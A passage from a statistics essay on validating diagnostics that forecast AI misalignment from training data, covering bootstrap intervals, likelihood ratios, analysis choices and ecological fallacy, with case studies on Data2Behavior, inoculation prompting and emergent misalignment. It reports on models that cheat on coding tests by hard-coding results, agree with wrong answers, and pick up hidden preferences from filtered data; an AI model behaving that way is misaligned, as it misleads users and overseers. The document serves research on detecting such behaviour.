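The bootstrap is a popular way to get a confidence interval without assuming a normal distribution. The percentile bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the observed points, with replacement, so some points can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the correlation, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works well if the observed points represent the population they came from, but five points are too few to do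 that.

With five datasets there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough to count them all. Only 4% of them contain all five datasets. Almost 10% contain just two different datasets, and r is exactly 1 or -1 in these draws because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Five draws repeat a single dataset five times, so their correlation is undefined.

In the running example, the middle 95% of the results spans 0.22 to exactly 1. The upper end comes from draws with only two different datasets, and it can't be right because a true correlation of 1 would have put all five points on a line. The lower end depends on a few draws made up of datasets A, B and C. It is well above Fisher's 0.06, so a team that reported the bootstrap interval would appear to have ruled out weak correlations that the data allow.

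Simulations show the same problem in somewhat larger samples. *Bootstrap CI variant simulations* (Pustejovsky, 2025) tested several bootstrap intervals on samples of 10 to 100 points. The percentile interval covered the true value less often than it should in the smaller samples and improved as n grew. The BCa interval, which corrects for bias and skew, should do better in theory but generally did worse. The studentized interval had almost the right coverage even at n = 10, but it was extremely wide there. *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap* (DelosReyes and Padilla, 2021) found that bootstrap intervals performed acceptably if at least one variable was normal, and otherwise only with more than 200 points. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable for small samples of non-normal data, which is where people most want to use it.

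### A case with 24 models

These checks can change how one reads a published result, even one with many more than five points. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 language models with brain scans of people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. "Alignment" here means similarity between a model's activations and the brain activity, not whether the model behaves well. The paper reports three positive correlations across models, all of similar size, and tests their robustness in an appendix. The first two involve the default mode network and the third involves the frontoparietal network, both sets of brain regions linked to creative thought.

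| Brain similarity correlated with | Pearson's r | BCa bootstrap interval | Range leaving out one model | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (default mode) | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.77 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Creativity score (default mode) | 0.52 | 0.07 to 0.76 | 0.40 to 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Creativity score (frontoparietal) | 0.46 | -0.06 to 0.77 | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.22 |

The checks support only the first of the three findings, although a reader who saw only Pearson's r would probably treat all three as about equally secure. The first finding's rank correlation is even higher than its r, and no single model accounts for it. The rank correlations for the two findings about creativity are at most half as large as r and not significant. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest of the 24 models, has the most influence on both. It is at the low end of the creativity scores, much as dataset E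 is at the high end of the running example. Without it, the third correlation falls from 0.46 to 0.29. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that these two estimates are less certain and suggest testing more small models.

The same appendix has a result much like the running example. Among the five Gemma-3 models, brain similarity correlated with model size at r = 0.90 (p = 0.04), with a Fisher interval of 0.09 to 0.99. The evidence is slightly stronger than in the example because similarity rose with every step up in size, and perfect rank agreement across five models has a two-sided permutation p of 0.017.

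A correlation that is strong within one model family can also be weak across families. When Ismayilzada and colleagues measured activations after the models had written their answers, the correlation with size was 0.95 across those five Gemma models but weak across all 24 models. They suggest that differences between families, such as training data and architecture, may partly explain this. Similarly, a diagnostic that a team has validated on five variants of one dataset could fail on a dataset from another source.

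### How much evidence the correlation provides

A p-value compares the data with only one possibility, a true correlation of zero. Someone deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic needs to compare several possibilities, which they can do with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 7 means the result is seven times as likely under the first hypothesis.

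Fisher's approximation makes the ratio easy to compute, because it treats z as normally distributed around atanh(ρ) with variance 1/(n - 3). To compare two possible true correlations, ρ₁ and ρ₂:

$$LR = \exp\left(\frac{n-3}{2}\left[(z - \operatorname{atanh}\rho_2)^2 - (z - \operatorname{atanh}\rho_1)^2\right]\right)$$

With five datasets, (n - 3)/2 is 1. To compare a true correlation of 0.8 with one of 0, the team needs atanh(0.8) = 1.099 and atanh(0) = 0. Their squared distances from z = 1.443 are 0.118 and 2.082, so the ratio is exp(2.082 - 0.118), or about 7. The table also lists the ratios that ten datasets with the same r would give.

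| Comparison of true correlations | Ratio with 5 datasets | Ratio with 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 against 0 | 7 | 960 |
| 0.8 against 0.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 0.8 against 0.5 | 2 | 11 |

The five datasets are moderate evidence that the diagnostic is strong rather than worthless, but they hardly distinguish a strong diagnostic from a weak one. A weak diagnostic is often a more realistic alternative than a worthless one. Most proposed scores measure something about the data that could plausibly have a slight connection with misalignment, so a true correlation of exactly zero was never very likely. A weak diagnostic, with a true correlation of 0.3, would often rank two datasets wrongly.

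Fisher's approximation is a little rough at n = 5. The exact distribution of r for normal data gives ratios of about 11 and 4 for the first two comparisons, instead of 7 and 3. Choosing 0.8 as the favoured hypothesis makes little difference, because even the best-fitting value, 0.894, has a ratio of only 8 against zero under the approximation.

The conclusion also depends on how plausible the diagnostic was beforehand, because the updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose one in five proposed diagnostics has a true correlation of 0.8 and the others have none. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 7 changes them to 7 to 4, a probability of 64%. A reader who began at even odds would reach 88%. Both figures assume that the team chose its diagnostic and outcome measure before it saw any results. If it tried several versions and reported the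 best one, the ratio is smaller.

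## Allow for choices made after seeing the outcomes

The p-values and intervals for the five datasets also assume choices made in advance, but most diagnostics have several settings with no obvious right value. A team that picks them after testing the fine-tuned models can hardly avoid noticing which ones give a higher correlation. Almost every part of the analysis can still change at that stage:

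| Choice | Examples of options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Activations from an early, middle or late layer of the network, or from all of them |
| Scaling coefficient | How strongly to add a dataset's average activations to the model |
| Score formula | The mean over rows, the maximum, or the share of rows above a cutoff |
| Outcome measure | Which questions to ask, and how low an answer must score to count as misaligned |
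| Level or change | The final rate of misaligned answers, or the rise from the untrained model |
| Groups included | All the datasets, or all except one that looks unusual |

In the running example, leaving out dataset C would raise r from 0.89 to 0.96, and a team could probably think of a reason to do it.

The options also multiply, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out for prompts, models, sampling settings and metrics. Five layers, two formulas and two outcome measures give 20 correlations. A team can end up with a stronger correlation because of these options without being dishonest or computing all 20. It might get a weak correlation from one layer, decide that another layer makes more sense, and stop there because the new result is strong. If the first result had been strong, it would not have tried the second layer.

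### How often a search succeeds by chance

If a diagnostic has no relation to the outcomes, a single test still has a 5% chance of giving p below 0.05. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Some of those results would be negative correlations, which the team would probably not report as a success. But a worthless diagnostic would match or beat the running example's r of +0.894 about 2% of the time if the team tried one version, and 34% of the time if it picked the best of 20.

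In practice, the choices are seldom independent. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, and two formulas applied to the same rows usually give similar scores, so the versions tend to succeed or fail together. If all 20 gave identical results, the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%. If every pair of test statistics correlated at 0.9, the chance would be about 15%. Overlap between the choices therefore reduces the problem, but removes it only when all the versions give identical results.

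Searches inside a model can be far larger than 20. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,089 locations in the open model Mistral-7B for places where the arrangement of demographic groups matches how their opinions differ in surveys. Of these locations, 1,024 were attention heads, small components that pass information between words. Robbani then shuffled the group labels repeatedly to destroy any real relation, and took the best head from each shuffle. To beat 95% of these shuffles, the best head with the true labels needed a correlation above 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group.

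The real maxima exceeded that in all six types of group, so the search had found something, but they were still too high. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45, which fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and measured its correlation on another.

### Why the winning correlation is too high

Selection exaggerates real relations as well as creating false ones. If a team tries several versions of a diagnostic and picks the one with the highest correlation, chance probably raised that correlation. Selecting for significance has the same effect even if the team tried only one version, because a correlation over five points must be high to be significant.

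Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true value. It depends on power, the probability that a study will get a significant result given the true effect. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and that significant results in the wrong direction become a problem below 10%. For five datasets with normally distributed data, the figures are:

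| True correlation | Power | Average size of significant r | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.93 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.93 | 1.9 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.1% |

The third column barely changes, so a reader can learn very little from the size of a significant correlation.

To use such a table, a reader needs a plausible true correlation from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. One is hard to find for a new diagnostic with no track record, so a reader can at best consider a range. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that reporting the smallest estimate that would have been significant, or adjusting the estimate for bias, is more useful. The running example's r of 0.89 is barely above that minimum, which should make a reader equally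 wary of it.

The best-known case of this error comes from brain imaging. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) asked researchers how they had obtained correlations, often above 0.8, between brain activity and personality traits (*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*). In 28 of 53 articles, the researchers had searched the brain for spots where activity correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation at those spots using the same data.

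To show how much selection can inflate a correlation, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept only the stocks with the strongest correlations, which averaged -0.87. They also warn that a scatter plot doesn't reveal this selection, because the selected noise also lies close to a line. A plot of five datasets can therefore help a reader spot a single extreme point, but not find out that the team tried 20 formulas.

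The usual correction for running many tests is to require a smaller p-value. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each over five datasets, r would have to reach about 0.98. This limits false positives but makes the exaggeration worse, because only the most inflated correlations pass. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) observed this in scans of several thousand people, reported in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Even in samples of 1,000, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their value in the full sample. The largest correlation between a single brain feature and a behavioural measure that held up in new data was only 0.16. Diagnostics may well have stronger true correlations, which would reduce the exaggeration, but their samples are hundreds of times smaller.

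### The example of Data2Behavior

*From Data to Behavior*, which introduced the task of forecasting behaviour from data under the name Data2Behavior, shows how much one choice can matter with four points. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues average the activations over the training data and add the result to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions. They do this at every layer l:

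$$h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha \, h^{(l)}$$

Here N is the number of training examples, hᵢ is the activation at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) of example i, a is the model's normal activation on the test question, and ã is the altered activation. α sets the strength of the addition. The idea is that if the data carry a hidden push towards some behaviour, adding their average activations will push the untrained model the same way.

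Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. For the four topics in the earlier table (Reagan, pandas, the UK and New York City), the training data came from a model prompted to love the topic. Any answers that seemed related to the topic were filtered out, leaving material such as number sequences. The outcome was how often the fine-tuned model named the topic when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place. Other tests used harmless instructions and computer code as training data, and the outcome was the success rate of 200 attack prompts.

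A keyword search and GPT-4o reading the data both found nothing suspicious in the four topic datasets, so the method picked up something they missed. But its forecasts were often much too low. On pandas, it forecast a rate of 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%.

#### The coefficient

The forecast depends heavily on α. In a test that averaged only four of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% with α at 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model stopped producing coherent text. The paper's main text describes selecting "the best result" over the range from 0 to 8. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model, the forecasts used the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

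The appendix describes a different rule, which is to take the coefficient that brings out the behaviour most strongly while the model remains coherent. A developer could apply this rule before training. The results on harmless instructions suggest that Wang and colleagues did follow it, since the forecasts they reported were not the most accurate ones available:

| Training data | Forecast, α = 1 | Forecast, α = 2 (reported) | After tuning |
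|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on safety topics | 43.25% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions on other topics | 46.90% | 52.10% | 44.85% |

The appendix rule can almost never forecast a fall. It uses the strongest result over a range of α, and an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the forecast should be at least as high as the starting rate. The rule got the direction right for three of the four topics, but guessing "up" every time would have done equally well. It was bound to miss the fall for the fourth topic, New York City.

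#### Three correlations from one table

Wang and colleagues do not report a correlation across the four topics, so the 0.79 given earlier and the figures below are new calculations from their published percentages for Qwen3-14B. The intervals use Fisher's method.

| Comparison | Pearson's r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast rate with final rate | -0.43 | -0.98 to 0.91 |
| Forecast change with actual change, both from the untrained model | 0.79 | -0.71 to 1.00 |
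| Forecast change with the difference from a model tuned on ordinary data | 0.71 | -0.79 to 0.99 |

So the same four forecasts can look worse than useless or very good. All three intervals cover most of the possible range, so none of these correlations is good evidence for or against the method.

The negative correlation between forecast and final rates comes mostly from New York City. The untrained model already named it 75.8% of the time, so its forecast rate was by far the highest, but its final rate was the lowest. Without New York City, the correlation is +0.42. Comparing changes instead of rates seems fairer, since the method is supposed to forecast the effect of training. But comparing changes also favours the method somewhat, because a topic that starts at 75.8% has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall, so both its forecast change and its actual change are likely to be low.

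The last comparison uses a model fine-tuned on ordinary data as the control. That tuning also made the model nearly stop naming New York City, with the rate falling to 0.8%. After tuning on the biased data, the rate was slightly higher, at 3.4%, so against this control the forecast direction was right for all four topics. (For the other three, Wang and colleagues treated small changes after ordinary tuning as zero.) This may be the best of the three comparisons because it isolates the effect of the biased data. But a team that had already seen all three results could make a reasonable argument for whichever comparison it preferred.

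### How to correct for the search

The simplest remedy is preregistration, which means writing down every choice before fine-tuning the models, ideally in a dated public document. The document should specify the layer, the coefficient or the rule for choosing it, the formula, the outcome measure and the criteria for excluding a dataset. The team can still try other versions later, as long as it reports them as exploratory.

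If it is too late for that, the team can report every version it tried. *Specification curve analysis* turns this into a formal method. The researcher lists all the defensible versions of an analysis, plots their results side by side, and tests them jointly. The paper applied this to three published findings and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. On a smaller scale, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the score cutoff for classifying an answer as misaligned between 50 and 90. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for three tasks and four models, so readers need not worry about the choice of cutoff.

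A team can also tune the diagnostic on some datasets and hold out the others for testing. Chen and colleagues also used separate validation data to set the probability above which a forecast counts as a "yes". Five datasets are too few to split this way, because tuning on three would leave two for the test, and a correlation over two points can only be 1 or -1.

The permutation test from the previous section can account for a search if the team repeats the entire search each time:

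1. Shuffle the outcomes among the datasets.
2. Compute the correlation for every version of the diagnostic and keep the best one.
3. Repeat this for all 120 possible orders.
4. Take as the p-value the share of orders whose best correlation is at least as high as the reported one.

Allowing for these choices needs no further training, because the team already has all the scores and outcomes. In the running example, five of the 120 orders reach the observed Spearman's correlation of 0.9, so the one-sided p is 0.042. Suppose the team computed the score at two layers and reported the better result. If the layers rank the datasets very differently, no order reaches 0.9 at both layers, so ten orders count and p doubles to 0.083. If the two rankings differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbours, two orders reach 0.9 at both layers, so eight orders count and p is 0.067.

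With five datasets, you can try only a few versions before even a perfect result fails the test. If the versions produce six different rankings of the datasets, six of the 120 possible orders match one of them perfectly. A perfect match then has a p-value of 0.05, which is not below the threshold.

It is a mistake to choose the best version first and then shuffle the outcomes only for that one. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated studies that predict people's health from sensor data, with eight candidate methods and no real effect. Shuffling only for the winner gave false positives in 24% of the simulated studies, whereas repeating the search after each shuffle gave 4%. These figures are rough because each comes from at most 30 simulations, but the difference is in the direction that theory predicts.

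The procedure works only for a search that the team can write down and rerun. Alve notes that it can't correct for choices the team made while developing the analysis, after seeing earlier results. If the team spent months adjusting its formula against the same five datasets, it would have to preregister the final version and test it on new datasets.

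## Check what averaging into groups does

In the running example, each diagnostic score is an average over the rows in a dataset. Averaging removes most of the variation between rows, so a correlation across dataset averages is often much higher than the correlation across individual rows. The two correlations can even have opposite signs. Social scientists use the term ecological fallacy for inferring a relation among individual items from a relation among group averages.

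### Robinson's census figures

The classic demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). At the time, many researchers correlated percentages across districts or states because they had no data on individuals. Robinson used the 1930 US census, which had both kinds of data, to compare correlations across groups with correlations across individuals, for people aged ten and over.

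| Illiteracy correlated with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | -0.526 | -0.619 |

In the first row, the relation has the same direction at every level but looks far stronger in the regional averages. In the second row, the direction changes. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the US, so being born abroad and being illiterate are positively correlated for individuals. The correlation is negative across regions because immigrants lived mostly where very few of the native-born were illiterate, and those regions had low illiteracy overall.

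The regional figures cannot show this because they give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people in each region, but not how many people were both. As Robinson points out, the same regional totals are compatible with many different individual correlations.

The correlations also grow stronger from states to regions. Merging small areas into larger ones averages out local differences that weaken the correlation. A team that combined 20 datasets into five topics would probably see its correlation rise for the same reason, although the diagnostic would be no better.

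### Splitting a correlation into two parts

A short derivation shows how the two levels fit together. Write each item's diagnostic score x as its group's average plus the item's deviation from that average, and do the same for its outcome y. The group averages and the deviations are uncorrelated, so the covariance of x and y is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part:

$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = r_b \, \sigma_{b,x} \, \sigma_{b,y} + r_w \, \sigma_{w,x} \, \sigma_{w,y}$$

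Here r_b is the correlation between the group averages, r_w is the correlation between the deviations within groups, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding part. Because the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-group share of the variance, σ_b is √ICC times the total standard deviation and σ_w is √(1 - ICC) times it. Dividing by the total standard deviations of x and y gives

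$$r = r_b \sqrt{\text{ICC}_x \, \text{ICC}_y} + r_w \sqrt{(1 - \text{ICC}_x)(1 - \text{ICC}_y)}$$

Robinson's paper has the same equation, rearranged to give the correlation between areas.

In practice, a team averages a limited number of items, m, from each group. As with the design effect, this divides only the within-group variances and covariance by m. The correlation between the observed averages is therefore

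$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{r_b \sqrt{\text{ICC}_x \, \text{ICC}_y} + \frac{r_w}{m} \sqrt{(1 - \text{ICC}_x)(1 - \text{ICC}_y)}}{\sqrt{\left(\text{ICC}_x + \frac{1 - \text{ICC}_x}{m}\right)\left(\text{ICC}_y + \frac{1 - \text{ICC}_y}{m}\right)}}$$

A single row's outcome here is the amount of misalignment that training on it would add. Suppose that only 5% of the variance in both scores and outcomes lies between datasets, so both ICCs are 0.05, and that r_b is 0.9. If scores are unrelated to outcomes within datasets, r_w is 0 and the correlation across individual rows is only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. With 200 rows per dataset, the dataset averages correlate at 0.045/(0.05 + 0.95/200) = 0.82.

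Now suppose r_w is -0.2, so that within a dataset, rows with higher scores tend to do slightly less harm. This could happen if the diagnostic responds to violent language and datasets full of such language are more harmful overall, but the most harmful rows in each dataset give calm, plausible bad advice. The correlation across rows is then 0.045 - 0.19 = -0.145, but the averages still correlate at 0.80.

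| Rows averaged per dataset | Correlation if r_w = 0 | Correlation if r_w = -0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | -0.15 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With 200 rows, increasing r_w from -1 to 1 would raise the correlation between averages only from 0.74 to 0.91. The Fisher interval for five datasets is much wider than this range, so five averages contain practically no information about the relation within datasets. The team usually can't measure that relation directly either, because it observes one outcome per trained model and none per row.

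### When the group level is the right one

Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones, and generations of researchers took this as a reason to distrust group data in general. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* objects to the resulting belief that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth. The ecological fallacy is a risk when the question is about individuals, but some questions are about groups. Public health researchers who reanalyzed Robinson's data make a similar case, according to an article from Harvard Medical School. They accept his original calculations but think scientists have drawn too broad a lesson from them.

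This reply is correct for many uses of a diagnostic. For a developer choosing between complete datasets, the correlation between averages is the relevant one. The row-level correlation of 0.045 would make the diagnostic look worthless even though it ranks whole datasets well.

A correlation between group averages shouldn't be applied to individual rows. If the within-group correlation r_w is -0.2, a developer who deletes a group's highest-scoring rows will tend to delete its less harmful ones, so filtering rows needs a separate test.

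Applying the result to groups formed differently is equally risky. Suppose the developer shuffles the rows of all the datasets together and splits them into new datasets of 200 rows each. The new datasets differ only by chance, and their averages correlate at the row-level value, which is 0.045 or -0.145 in the two cases above. Real datasets are seldom random mixtures, but a developer might well compare several samples from one large collection. A validation on datasets from clearly different sources provides little evidence about that comparison.

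### Choosing inoculation prompts

In the work on inoculation prompting by Wichers and colleagues, the points are prompts, and the groups are less obvious. In their method, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. For example, if the training data contain code that cheats by hard-coding the expected test result, the developer adds a request for code that passes only the given test. The developer removes the request at test time, and the model cheats less than it would have after ordinary training. The likely reason, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, is that if the prompt already makes the model cheat, training puts little pressure on the model itself to change.

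This suggests a way to choose a prompt without training on each candidate. The developer tries the candidates on the untrained model and picks the one that elicits the most unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues give a rough mathematical argument for this, assuming that the model learns to match its training data fully:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k \, (T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

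T_before and T_after are the levels of the behaviour under ordinary prompts before and after training. T_data is its level in the training data, T_prompt is the level that the inoculation prompt elicits from the untrained model, and k is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the untrained model cheats 5% of the time under ordinary prompts, cheating appears in 90% of the training data, and k is 1. The trained model would then cheat 35% of the time under ordinary prompts if the inoculation prompt elicits 60% cheating, and 5% of the time if it elicits 90%.

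In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues estimated k at each of 32 points and found it consistently close to 1, though slightly lower for large effects. The points come from eight traits measured in each of four combinations of training data and prompt, so they are closer to four independent points than to 32. A prompt that asked for playful answers kept the model from learning both playfulness and the empathy it was supposed to learn, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

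#### The five correlations

Wichers and colleagues tested the selection rule in five cases, using every inoculation prompt they had tried plus some neutral and unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English." They report the correlations but not the number of prompts used for each, so the counts below come from their lists of training prompts. The intervals use Fisher's method.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Inoculation prompts | Neutral or unrelated prompts | r | 95% interval |
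|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | Mixtral Instruct | 4 | 5 | 0.57 | -0.15 to 0.90 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers in arithmetic | Gemma 2B Instruct | 16 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Using a misleading cue to rate reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Toxic replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | 5 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Cheating on coding tests | Qwen 2 7B base | 4 | 5 | none | none |

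If the plots left out some of the neutral prompts, the intervals should be wider. The prompts are also not fully independent, because five of the 16 inoculation prompts for the arithmetic task are nearly identical to another prompt, with "Special instruction" added in front.

The outcomes are more reliable than in many such validations because each is an average over at least five training runs with different seeds, and at least ten for the review task. Mixtral is probably an exception, because its error bars reflect only the choice of test problems. One figure in the paper also gives its correlation as 0.60 instead of 0.57, but the interval includes zero either way.

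The selection rule failed in the fifth case. None of the inoculation prompts elicited any cheating from the untrained Qwen 2 model, so they all had the same score. Wichers and colleagues think the model didn't follow the instructions because it had no instruction training. Yet all four prompts reduced cheating, and with two of them the trained model wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. A developer who required a high score would have rejected all of them. The sample size for a claim that the rule works in new settings is five, including this failure.

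#### How much comes from the gap between kinds of prompt

Each correlation includes both inoculation prompts and other prompts. Unrelated instructions elicited little unwanted behaviour and did little to prevent it, so their points fall in one corner of the plot. The gap between the two groups can produce a substantial correlation by itself.

The decomposition shows how large the gap has to be. With only two groups, the correlation between their averages is 1 if the group higher on one measure is also higher on the other. If the measures are unrelated within each kind of prompt, r_w is 0 and the overall correlation is √(ICC_x × ICC_y), where each ICC is now the share of variance explained by the kind of prompt. A share of 57% in both measures would give an r of 0.57 even if the score were useless for comparing one inoculation prompt with another.

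For Mixtral, which has four prompts of one kind and five of the other, this requires the two averages to differ by about 2.3 within-kind standard deviations on both measures. For the Reddit task, it requires about 3.0. Gaps of that size are plausible when one kind of prompt asks for the behaviour and the other doesn't mention it. The review task would need a gap of about 6.4, so its correlation of 0.90 probably also reflects a real relation among the inoculation prompts.

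This matters because nobody needs a diagnostic to rule out "Answer in English" as an inoculation prompt. The developer's real choice is among prompts that all ask for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues do not report separate correlations for those prompts, and with four to six of them in three of the settings, the intervals would have been too wide to be useful. Their individual results are mixed:

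- On the Reddit task, strongly worded requests for mean replies reduced toxicity more than weaker ones did, as the rule predicts.
- On the arithmetic task, three prompts elicited a lot of agreement but did not work well. One prompt that worked told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing only the word "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.
- With Mixtral, showing the model an example of cheating elicited no cheating before training but worked well as an inoculation prompt.

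Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with similar elicitation rates sometimes performed very differently. For the arithmetic task, they claim only that the score can filter out the poorest candidates. This fits the data, since every arithmetic prompt that elicited no extra agreement also failed to inoculate. But the failure with Qwen 2 shows that a low score doesn't always identify a poor prompt.

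#### What later work found

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to testing the relation within one kind. It used a rebuilt version of the arithmetic task with 16 inoculation prompts, each placed in one of two positions and trained with four seeds. The elicitation score only weakly predicted how well a specific prompt worked. It gave a coarse signal about which position worked better, but that is a difference between groups.

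The same paper found a problem with the outcome. Placing the prompts after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models gave a genuine correction in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's result. The original arithmetic correlation used one minus the agreement rate as its outcome, which would count all of these responses as successes.

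Researchers disagree about how large the gap between the two kinds of prompt is. In a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that two relevant prompts reduced emergent misalignment while an irrelevant one did not. But Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that fixed irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed traits too. They suggest that the model learns to show a trait only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt says. They examined seven setups but trained only one seed for each point, so some of the differences may be noise. If they are right, part of an inoculation prompt's benefit doesn't depend on what the prompt elicits, so the elicitation score can't predict that part.

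*Inoculation Adapters* examined three setups in which the prompts failed to elicit the trait: a cipher the model did not know, hate speech it refused to write, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in all three. Unlike the Qwen 2 result, this supports using the score to reject prompts.

The outcomes also depend on the prompts in the final test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that one inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the test had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). With some system prompts, the rate rose to 13%. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. A selection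 rule validated only on neutral test prompts might therefore rank inoculation prompts differently from one validated on the varied prompts that users write.

### A check within groups

If the data contain several points per group, a team can compute the correlation within each group. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) provides a good example. Its diagnostic, COMPASS, predicts whether two trained models will combine well and has nothing to do with a model's values. The score is the similarity of the two models' internal representations multiplied by an estimate of how much similarity their types of training allow.

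In one application, the developer connects an image model to a language model so that a search can match pictures with captions. Across 72 pairs of models, COMPASS correlated with search accuracy at about 0.9. Some families of image model are much better suited to this than others, so the correlation might only have reflected differences between families. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within each of the six families and found rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.87. Each family has only 10 to 13 pairs, which makes the individual figures imprecise, but all six are positive and most are high, so the score evidently does more than distinguish between families.

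The result was different for the other application, in which a developer averages the weights of two copies of one starting model, each fine-tuned on a different task, to get a model that can do both. Gröger and colleagues tried all 28 pairs of eight tasks with each of 14 starting models, for 392 merges in total. The overall correlation between the score and the accuracy that the merged model kept was 0.70. Within a single starting model, the correlation had a median of only 0.28 and ranged from -0.13 to 0.75.

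The overall correlation (0.70) is much higher than the within-model correlation (0.28) because 74% of the variance in the outcome lies between starting models. This limits the weight on r_w in the decomposition to at most √(1 - 0.74), or 0.51, so the within-model correlation contributes no more than about 0.14 to the overall 0.70. (This is approximate, because 0.28 is a median of rank correlations.) The rest comes from differences between starting models. A developer who is free to choose the starting model can use the higher figure, but one who already has a model and wants to know which two tasks to merge should expect something closer to 0.28. When Gröger and colleagues computed the score on data from the two tasks in question, the median within-model correlation rose to 0.44.

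Leaving out one group at a time would not have revealed this. With each starting model removed in turn, the correlation across the remaining merges stayed between 0.67 and 0.71, because the other 13 models still differed from each other. This shows that no single model was responsible for the correlation, but it does not test the relation within models.

The team in the running example can't do a within-group check on its five datasets because each has only one outcome. If it had used 20 datasets from four sources, it could at least have compared the correlation within each source with the overall correlation.

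### One outcome for many kinds of misbehaviour

Averaging also affects the outcome. A rate of misaligned answers combines lies, insults, dangerous advice and other failures into one number, so two models can have the same rate and misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure this. It scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items. For each behaviour, it compares the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′, as a share of the room for increase:

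$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and compared these shifts with the usual single rate, which comes from the eight questions in the original study of emergent misalignment. The single rate measured overall size well. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight shifts was 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models.

The single rate was much less informative about the type of misbehaviour. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, the median difference was 0.28 on the behaviour where each pair differed most. Measuring the same model on different random samples of test items gave a difference of only 0.07. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so differences between seeds may account for some of the remaining gap.

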